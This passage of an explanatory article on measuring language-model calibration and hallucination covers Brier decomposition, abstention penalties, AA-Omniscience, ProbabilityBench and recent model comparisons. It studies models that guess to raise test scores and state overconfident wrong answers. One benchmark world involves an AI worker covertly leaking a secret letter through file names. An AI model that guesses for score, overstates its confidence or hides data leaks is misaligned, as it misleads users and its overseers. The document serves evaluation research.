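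ECE can also jump when the predictions hardly change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this with a predictor that gives two cases a probability of one half and then shifts them slightly apart. For example, if a model gives one right and one wrong answer, both with a confidence of 0.50, they are perfectly calibrated as a group and ECE is 0. If the right answer moves to 0.51 and the wrong one to 0.49, each becomes its own group, with a gap of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE rises to 0.49. Yet the confidences have improved slightly, and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

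Finally, accuracy in small groups of answers varies by chance, and *V-ECE* (2026) explains that this noise makes the binned estimate of calibration error positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a bin holds ten unrelated answers, each with a stated and true 80% chance of being right, the gap between confidence and accuracy averages almost 10 percentage points.

### AUROC

To calculate AUROC for the example, the analyst pairs each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, making 2,400 pairs. For Model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,581 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 81, and the two tie in 738. Counting each tie as half gives (1,581 + 738/2) / 2,400, or about 0.81. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

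Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be very overconfident without lowering its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model B stated 0.99 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its Brier score would be 0.34, which is worse than if it stated 0.5 for everything. AUROC is a good measure for an engineer who has time to check the 20 least certain answers out of 100, since that requires only the order, but a poor one for somebody who has a single answer marked 90%.

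### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates the two. Take a group of answers with the same confidence c and accuracy a. By the algebra in the proof above, the group's average Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all groups, and writing ā for overall accuracy, gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

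- reliability = average of (c − a)²
- resolution = average of (a − ā)²
- uncertainty = ā(1 − ā)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower values are better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and higher values are better. Uncertainty is the score a model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
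|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.240 | 0.150 |

Model B's score is 0.004 worse because of miscalibration and 0.094 better because its confidence separates good answers from bad ones. The 0.004 is the reliability term, which equals the square of the model's root-mean-square calibration error. The split into these terms is exact when all the answers in a group share one confidence, but wider bins, which mix different confidences, leave a remainder.

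*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this three-way split to Murphy (1973) and calls a forecast useful if its Brier score is below its uncertainty term. Model B passes this test, but Model A does not, because its score equals its uncertainty term. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended the split beyond squared error to strictly proper scores in general, for outcomes with any finite number of categories.

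The uncertainty term changes with a language model's accuracy because each model is graded on its own answers, whereas weather forecasters who predict the same rain share one uncertainty term. A third model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. This is better than Model B's 0.15, even though the third model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that is right 5% of the time and always states 0.05 also scores 0.0475. To compare how well models of different accuracy know their limits, an analyst can report the share of the uncertainty term that the confidence removes, 1 − Brier/uncertainty. This share is 0.375 for Model B and zero for each of the two models with constant confidence.

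*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) describes a real case in which relying on calibration error alone led to a bad choice. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers, which means adjusting their probabilities after training. They used histogram binning, which takes one class at a time and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. The adjusted probabilities for an image then no longer sum to 1, so the usual next step is to rescale them. Gupta and Ramdas found that skipping this step greatly reduced calibration error.

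Resin rescored the same predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the recommended method cut the miscalibration term from 0.039 to 0.003, averaged over seven classifiers. But the Brier score worsened from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. (Resin multiplies the Brier score and its parts by 100.) Resin also tested the rescaling step with a smoothed version of isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities without reversing their order. This combination lowered miscalibration only to 0.033, but it improved the Brier score to 0.320 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to any system that states probabilities.

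### Scoring tests that allow abstention

Many tests never ask for a confidence. They let the model answer or decline, and the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. With probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining to answer scores 0, then a model with probability p of being right has a positive expected score for answering only if p > k/(1 + k). With k = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The threshold is 50% with k = 1, 75% with k = 3, and 90% with k = 9. The Omniscience Index that Jackson and colleagues compute from their specialist test uses k = 1.

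If Models A and B answer only when their confidence exceeds the bar, their totals over 100 questions are:

| Penalty k | Bar | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 − 40 = 20 | 51 − 9 = 42 |
| 3 | 75% | 0, abstains throughout | 51 − 27 = 24 |
| 8 | 89% | 0, abstains throughout | 51 − 72 = −21 |
| 9 | 90% | 0, abstains throughout | 0, abstains throughout |

The two models have the same accuracy. Model B scores higher when the penalty for wrong answers is moderate, but small calibration errors matter most when the penalty is high. At k = 8, Model B answers 60 questions with 90% confidence but gets only 85% of them right, so it scores lower than a model that answers no questions.

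The Brier score summarizes performance across all such penalties. If the bar is t, the points can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model then loses 1 − t whenever it withholds a right answer and t whenever it gives a wrong one. Averaged over all bars from 0 to 1, this loss is exactly half the Brier score. A test for one known use can set a single penalty, whereas the Brier score suits a model whose users differ in how much an error harms them.

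Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. The o4-mini model was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but with a penalty of k = 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

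A model can adjust its threshold only if it is told the penalty. The paper proposes adding to each question an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and states the penalty, t/(1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested such instructions on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Their instructions expressed the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which sets the same confidence threshold. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the prompt stated the rule, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

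*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, scores products that answer from a store of documents with k = 4, a threshold of 80%, without telling them the rule. This measures how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden rules are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely state a threshold. But under a hidden rule, the score depends on a model's default threshold as well as on how well it knows its limits. A model that knows its limits very well will do badly if its default threshold is 50% and the grader's is 80%. Training can build in such a default, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty fixes one threshold. Testing at several stated penalties, or collecting a confidence for every answer, avoids the problem.

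### The case against calibration as the only criterion

Matta and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough to judge a model's confidence, for three reasons. First, a model can be calibrated while stating the same confidence for every answer, as Model A does. Second, calibration depends on the mix of questions, as in the earlier example of documented and undocumented ones. Third, a model can look calibrated over a whole test because errors in different parts of the test cancel. If Model A always states 60% confidence and gets 45 of 50 questions right in one subject and 15 of 50 in another, its ECE is 0 over the whole test and 0.30 within each subject.

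Matta and colleagues illustrate this with the questions that a model answered wrongly, on which any confidence above zero counts as miscalibrated. That standard is too strict, because even a perfect forecaster would fail on cases selected by their outcome. The same objection is fair when the test is split by subject or difficulty, which the analyst can do before seeing the grades.

The third reason is that calibrated confidences can contradict each other. A model might give 80% confidence to each of two incompatible answers, or be more confident on a hard question than on an easier one contained in it. For example, anyone who knows when the author of *Hamlet* died can say when Shakespeare died once told that he wrote it, so a model should be no more confident in its first answer than in its second. ECE misses such contradictions because it compares confidence with grades and never compares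 one question with another.

Researchers tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, for inconsistencies in its confidence. On 1,500 SimpleQA questions, its stated confidences in all the different answers to a question should have summed to 1, but the sums were off by 5.06 on average. When confidence was measured by how often sampled answers agreed, the model was more confident in its answer to a two-step question than in its answer to the easier second step 31% of the time. The rate was as low as 4.9% for measures that clustered near certainty, but only because values that are all close to 1 leave little room for inconsistency.

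The 31% figure probably overstates the problem, because each confidence score came from only 16 samples. If the model's real rate of agreement were 70% on both questions, chance alone would put the two scores in the wrong order about four times in ten. But Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were substantial, and chance is less likely to explain those.

The experiment also doesn't show a signal that was well calibrated but incoherent. On SimpleQA, the root-mean-square calibration error was large for stated confidence (0.778), P(True) (0.700) and sampling agreement (0.251). The paper's comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human feedback is better evidence that calibration can mislead. On 200 questions, the further training lowered the calibration error of sampling agreement from 0.365 to 0.325, which on its own would look like an improvement, but AUROC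 fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense defend calibration. People and automated agents that use a model see only its text, so they can act on a stated 90% only if such answers are right about 90% of the time. Ranking answers well by confidence does not help someone who has one answer and a decision to make. The two researchers found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, so in practice neglect of calibration is a bigger problem than overreliance on it.

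These positions are compatible, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also recognize that a constant confidence can bring ECE close to zero. A developer can repair calibration error more easily than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Relabeling Model B's 0.9 as 0.85 and its 0.3 as 0.225 removes its calibration error and leaves its AUROC at 0.81. No relabeling can help Model A, because it gives the same number to right and wrong answers. But relabeling, like fitting a probe, takes many questions with known answers, so in a field with little documentation a user may have to rely on the model's stated confidence as it is.

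### Tests in which the right probability is known

Ordinary tests show whether an answer was right, but not whether 70% was the right confidence in that case. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented small worlds in which they can calculate the exact probability of an outcome. Each world has hidden factors with known frequencies and a fixed rule that determines the outcome from them. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the factors. To get the true probability, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the combinations of factors that fit the memo, then calculate what share of that total comes from combinations that produce the outcome.

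One world concerns an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter by hiding it at a set position in a file name. The worker does this half the time, and otherwise the letter at that position is random. Suppose the memo lists eight possible letters for the secret, and the letter in the file name is one of them. That letter had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing if the worker was leaking and a 1 in 26 chance if not. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26), or about 0.765. The other two worlds are about whether a journal or conference accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts.

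Dai and colleagues score a stated probability q against the true one, p*, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p* ln(p*/q) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*)/(1 − q))

This is the expected logarithmic score of q minus that of p*. The subtraction removes the part of the score that no forecaster could avoid. In the file-name case, stating 0.765 gives 0, and stating 0.9 gives 0.077.

The study compared 16 systems, half of them generative language models and half specialized decision models, giving each 25 example memos with outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the paper-acceptance world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two. More examples could make estimates worse. In the paper-acceptance world, GPT-5.6 Luna's mean divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

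Known probabilities also let researchers test the scores themselves. In the paper-acceptance world, about 24% of submissions succeed, so stating 24% for every paper is perfectly calibrated. The divergence shows that this forecast is uninformative, because the true probability varies from paper to paper. Dai and colleagues also fed the true probabilities into a standard estimate of calibration error within subgroups. The correct result is zero, but the estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, shrinking as the samples grew. An analyst can run the same check before a real test to learn how much apparent miscalibration to expect from chance, given the number of questions available.

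The worlds are artificial, and their memos come from fixed templates. They test whether a model can infer a probability from a description and some examples, not whether it can recognize that it doesn't remember a fact. The heating value of coke is fixed at 24.8, so this kind of calculation can't determine how confident a model should be in its answer. For factual questions, analysts still have to grade many answers and compare the results with the stated confidence.

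## Tests on specialist questions with settled answers

When questions have settled answers, testers can grade thousands of replies and measure how often a model answers when it should have declined. AA-Omniscience, the source of the coke question, does this for 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics as one field.

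### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues generated the 6,000 questions with an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent takes a fact from an authoritative source, writes a question with a short, exact answer, and then revises or discards it. For example, many cases could answer "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the agent changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when someone last modified the documentation for Python 3.13, because the answer concerns the source rather than programming. The agent also filters out near-duplicates. Trials on models from many leading developers helped keep the final set difficult.

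The models under test have no search tools or documents. Their instructions name the topic, ask for only the answer, and say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The instructions don't state the penalty for an error, so each model has to decide how confident to be before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. It agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. The grading instructions contain at least one error. They require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but they also give 1.75 as a correct answer for a height of 1.73 meters.

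Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The two main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

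When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) had the best accuracy, at 39% each. The hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly, was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39 of every 100 questions, and GPT-5 to about 49.

| Per 100 questions | Grok 4 | GPT-5 (high) |
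|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 39 |
| Wrong | 0.64 × 61 = 39 | 0.81 × 61 = 49 |
| Partly right or no answer | 22 | 12 |
| Omniscience Index | about 0 | about −10 |

The two models tie on accuracy, but someone who acted on every answer would go wrong ten more times per 100 questions with GPT-5.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and declined questions combined, so it differs from the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it later correctly answers ten of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it still gets only 20 wrong. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy, like the two in the table.

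A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to declining everything, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole one. Neither measure uses a stated confidence, so the test shows only whether a model was confident enough by its own standard to answer, not how confident it was in each answer it gave.

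### Why most tests reward guessing

The index responds to the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests score only accuracy, so a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 50 answers and guesses the rest can expect 62.5 points, while a model that knows the same 50 and admits ignorance on the others gets 50. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess. The paper recommends changing how the widely used tests are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in all the others.

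The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. Developers all face much the same public tests, yet hallucination rates at launch ranged from 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 81% for GPT-5, and were even higher for some other models. Choices made in training must account for a good part of that range. Low rates aren't always a sign of good judgment. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more than half of the questions but still got more wrong (about 22% of the test, by the formula) than right (16%).

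### Standings since the launch

The launch results are now mainly of historical interest. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Shortly afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so its scores are not comparable with those of 2025. Even so, the leaders in early November 2026 scored far higher than the leaders at launch. Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46.

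Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its index, implies that it answered about 59% right and about 5% wrong. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the two would be almost level, at about 57 for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Carbon.

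Developers could train on the 10% of questions that are public, but there is little sign that this has inflated the scores. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions, and an average difference of 0.2 points.

Abstention now also counts in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed general ranking. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, reports that version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of non-hallucinated answers. This weakens the incentive to guess, but because of how the hallucination rate is calculated, a model can lose points by replacing an abstention with a right answer. If a model with Fable 5.1's figures did so on one question in every 100, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination.

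Different models lead in different fields. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and the science group. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Artificial Analysis scales its published scores within each field, from the worst model to the best. A lawyer can use these scores to choose between models, but they can't show whether a given model is more reliable on law than on engineering. Raw scores would not settle that either, because the agent may have written harder questions in one field than in another.

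### Facts that models rarely learn

All the answers in AA-Omniscience come from published sources, but the test does not show how much models learn of published facts that are rarely repeated. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested this with 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. A language model that was not being tested wrote one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then answered every question eight times. The researchers called a fact known if at least 75% of a model's valid answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

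Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts about the most-viewed subjects, at least 58% were unknown for each model. Training data usually includes Wikipedia, so a model may well have been trained on a fact that it cannot produce. The true shares of unknown facts are probably somewhat lower, because the automatic grader disagreed with a more careful one on 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones.

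The paper's title refers to how much the models' gaps in knowledge overlap. For two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one. The same measure for known facts was only 16% to 61%. Much of this contrast would arise by chance when models fail on most of the facts. If two models each failed on a random 85%, their unknown sets would overlap by 74% and their known sets by 8%. Aijaz and colleagues also compare the overlaps with chance, and find that the models share more knowledge than ignorance by that standard: known sets overlap 5 to 12 times as much as chance would produce, and unknown sets 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. The high absolute overlap in unknown facts still matters in practice, because a person whose model can't answer a rare question is unlikely to get the answer from another model of this kind.

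A single answer was nearly as good as eight for finding facts a model did not know. When the single answer was wrong, the full set of eight confirmed the fact as unknown 91% to 97% of the time, whereas calling every fact unknown would have been right 71% to 88% of the time. But the tester has to know that the answer is wrong, so the method helps someone who already has the answer key map a model's gaps with fewer queries. The same limitation applies to a simulation in the paper, in which confident errors by Gemma-4-12B on the Arabic questions fell from 90.3% to 1.6%. The simulated system let the model answer only if a trial answer had matched the key.

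A probe can flag a fact that a model doesn't know without being given the correct answer. Aijaz and colleagues fitted one to each of three models, reading the activations just before the model began its answer. The probes separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and the subject's popularity at most 0.60, so the probes detected more than obscurity. Sorting real questions would be harder, because the researchers left out the weak facts and used only unknown facts that the model had missed all eight times. They also needed thousands of facts with known answers to fit each probe.

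Reasoning before answering helped little. Turning on reasoning raised Gemma-4-12B's share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. On a subset of 150,001 facts, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 20 times as much reasoning at its highest effort as at its lowest, and its share of known facts in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. Both models reasoned about twice as long on unknown facts, so longer reasoning may be a sign that an answer is a guess. A third model, Qwen3.6-35B, showed no such difference.

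The models also differed in how often they expressed doubt about facts they didn't know, and a model's behavior in one language did not reliably predict its behavior in the other. Llama-3.1-8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. All of these results come from five open models and a single subject area, and the largest model is much less capable than the best current models.

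### Tests with invented names

A question about an invented bacterium has a known right answer even in a thinly documented field, because the correct reply is that nothing can be known about it. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names in four sets of 50. One set pairs two English words ("Blue Apple"), one pairs two Latin words ("Corpus magnum"), one pairs a real genus with an invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and one pairs an invented genus with a real species name ("Pseudobacterium coli").

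The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each name as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also let the model reply that it had no information. A refusal or a "no information" reply earns 3 points, "limited" earns 2, "intermediate" 1 and "extensive" 0. The leading models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge on at most 0.5% of the prompts, while the weakest did so on about 65%. The absurd names alone can't explain the leaders' low rate, because even if all their errors had fallen in one set of 50 names, they would have failed on only about 2% of that set.

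It is unclear how the models recognized the fakes. They may only have detected odd names, since "Phantasmus" sounds like a joke and "Pseudobacterium" means "false bacterium". A model familiar with how biologists name things could reject these names without being able to tell when it has read almost nothing about a real but obscure species. A model could also get full marks by saying it knows nothing about any bacterium, including *E. coli*.

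To catch models that disclaim knowledge of everything, Münch and colleagues run a second test on thousands of real species. They compare a model's self-rated knowledge of each species with the number of Google results for its name, reasoning that a model should claim more knowledge of well-documented species. A model that rated species by fame would do well even if the facts it gave about them were wrong. Neither test checks any claim about a bacterium, such as the temperature at which it grows best. A more demanding test would mix invented names with obscure real ones of the same form and ask about a property that the testers can look up for the real ones.

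### Whether calibration in one field holds in another

A developer who finds a model well calibrated on general questions would like to assume the same for medicine or engineering. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, offer some support for this as far as discrimination goes. They tested five models on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, on the academic subjects of MMLU, and on medical entrance questions from MedMCQA. The models wrote their own answers and then judged them in several ways, including P(True). The figures for P(True) from the most accurate and the least accurate model are:

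| | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, accuracy | 65% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-3-3B, accuracy | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| Ministral-3-3B, AUROC | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialized, but AUROC showed no consistent decline. On medical questions, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the large one did, although it answered half as many correctly. The AUROC values were modest, however. Kapikiran and colleagues report steadier results when they pick the best of nine methods for each model and dataset, but that choice requires an answer key for the field.

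Since AUROC doesn't reflect the overall level of confidence, these results don't justify reusing a rule such as "act on anything above 80%" in a new field. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on medical questions than on misconceptions. The model would have stayed calibrated only if its average confidence fell by the same amount, and the study didn't measure whether it did.

A model tuned on a specialist field can be worse calibrated there than the general model it was built from. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had tuned on medical text. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. But UltraMedical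 was clearly more overconfident, and its high-confidence answers were less often correct.

In the other task, the models judged whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, meaning a term a layperson is unlikely to understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. When the two disagreed and UltraMedical was wrong, it had almost always called an ordinary term jargon. Its average preference for the wrong option in these cases corresponded to a confidence of about 95%, and the equivalent figure for the general model was about 84%.

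This second result is weaker than it looks because of how Keng and Sun built the answer key. Medical experts had marked every term in the test as hard for readers with little schooling. The researchers then relabeled a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled an everyday one in a dictionary, so UltraMedical may have agreed with the original experts in some of its supposed mistakes. The finding of overconfidence on definitions does not have this problem, but it comes from one pair of small models. It shows that specialist tuning can raise confidence without adding knowledge, but not how often that happens.

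Differences within one model can be larger still. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models several short tests of confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one test, with 88 out of 100, and the worst on another, with 41. In the first, it answered 24 questions and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. In the second, it answered 12 factual questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100, giving 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other. The grader marked eight of the 12 answers right and rejected a ninth only because it included a physicist's middle initial.

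The 47-point gap doesn't measure a difference between subjects, because the two scores are calculated differently. The first is a correlation between confidence and correctness, so it measures whether a model is more confident when it is right, not how confident it is overall. The second starts from the Brier score and subtracts up to 30 points from models whose confidence hardly varies. Oliveira set the thresholds for those deductions after seeing the results, and reports that other reasonable thresholds give a gap of 30 to 56 points. Whatever the scoring, a person who planned to double-check any answer below 90% confidence on the second test would have checked none of this model's errors. The same model's confidence ratings were more informative on the 1-to-10 scale, so part of the problem may be how it was asked about its confidence.

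### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Several tests from 2026 show clear improvement. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private questions with four options each and asked 15 models for an answer and a probability. A quarter of the questions were about objects moving in space, a quarter were exact calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The last quarter were meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

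The last column of the table shows the share of the uncertainty term that confidence removes. This share is calculated from the published accuracy and Brier scores, and it adjusts for differences in accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 28% |
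| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −48% |

Each new version of Claude Opus did better than the last, and most of the gain from 4.5 to 4.6 came from better confidence estimates, since accuracy barely changed. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, and would have improved its score by stating 55% confidence in every answer.

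The best two models matched the volunteer's Brier score. After adjusting for accuracy, however, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative, and much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's good score came from answering more questions correctly. One person's results on 200 questions can't establish a general human standard, especially as that person could look things up.

The supposedly unknowable questions also raise a doubt about the test. The volunteer got 28% of them right, which is close to chance. The strongest models' stated confidence was 25%, but they were right much more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as harmless underconfidence. It could also mean that the wording of the options gave some answers away, and that the models' stated confidence failed to reflect this usable evidence.

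A study of portraits found that calibration improved within about four weeks. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 faces was a photograph or AI-generated, and how confident they were. Among the 14 models tested in June 2026, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Among five models released in July, average confidence ranged from 5.7 points below accuracy to 3.3 points above it, and for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol the two differed by 0.1 points. Discrimination, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, also improved. Gpt-5.6-sol was on average 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, whereas for most of the June models the difference was within 2 points.

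An average gap can be near zero even when a model makes errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Fable 5 recognized every AI-generated face but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. If half of the faces are real, the model is always right when it answers "real" but right only about 81% of the time when it answers "AI". Kim and colleagues also found that about a quarter of all verdicts changed at least once when they varied the four labeled examples in the prompt, though some of that reflects ordinary variation between runs. For Fable 5, 11% of verdicts changed.

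*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models, again including gpt-5.6-sol and Fable 5, on 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, with each question run three times. In one condition the models had only the relevant files, and in the other they had to find them among many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant files, gpt-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%, so it was overconfident by about 16 points on documents, although it was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits.

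Fable 5 did better. When it stated 90% to 100% confidence, it was right 94.8% of the time with only the relevant files and 88.9% with the full set, close to its average stated confidence of about 94% in both cases. Across both conditions, it gave 46 answers with 80% to 89% confidence, and only 65% of them were right. A user could therefore treat any answer from Fable 5 with a stated confidence below 90% as doubtful, but gpt-5.6-sol's stated confidence was almost no help in identifying doubtful answers when it had only the relevant files.

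The audit somewhat overstates the models' overconfidence because its automatic grader rejected some right answers. It could mark "$8.4M" wrong if the answer key listed "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of about 1,470 grades, all from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions also conflicted with their own source documents. The correction matters most for the audit's most quotable figure, the share of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence when the models had to search the full set of files. That share fell from 72% to about 50% under Sánchez's provisional regrading.

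## Seed questions: judging experts when few answers are known

In a thinly documented field, a tester may find only 20 questions with trustworthy answers. If a model is really right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on n unrelated questions has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 20 questions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the model could easily score 70% or 90%. Reducing it to 2 points takes 400 questions.

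A test of 20 questions can still expose gross overconfidence. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 16 right, it is probably overconfident, because a calibrated model would get 16 or fewer right only about 1.6% of the time. If it states 90% confidence, a calibrated model would do that badly 13% of the time, so the tester couldn't tell whether the model was mildly overconfident or just unlucky.

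Expected calibration error (ECE) needs even more questions, because the chance gaps in small groups of answers, described earlier, don't cancel when averaged. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers each at 50%, 80% and 90% confidence has an ECE of almost 0.10 on average, so an ECE of 0.10 on 30 questions is no evidence of miscalibration. Forty answers per group would roughly halve the noise.

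People who question human experts have the same problem and have worked on it for longer. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting experts to state their judgments as probabilities. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardize the procedure in 1975 and found big differences between the experts. Elicitation suits quantities that can be measured in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, and is unnecessary for quantities already measured, such as the speed of light.

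### Cooke's Classical Model

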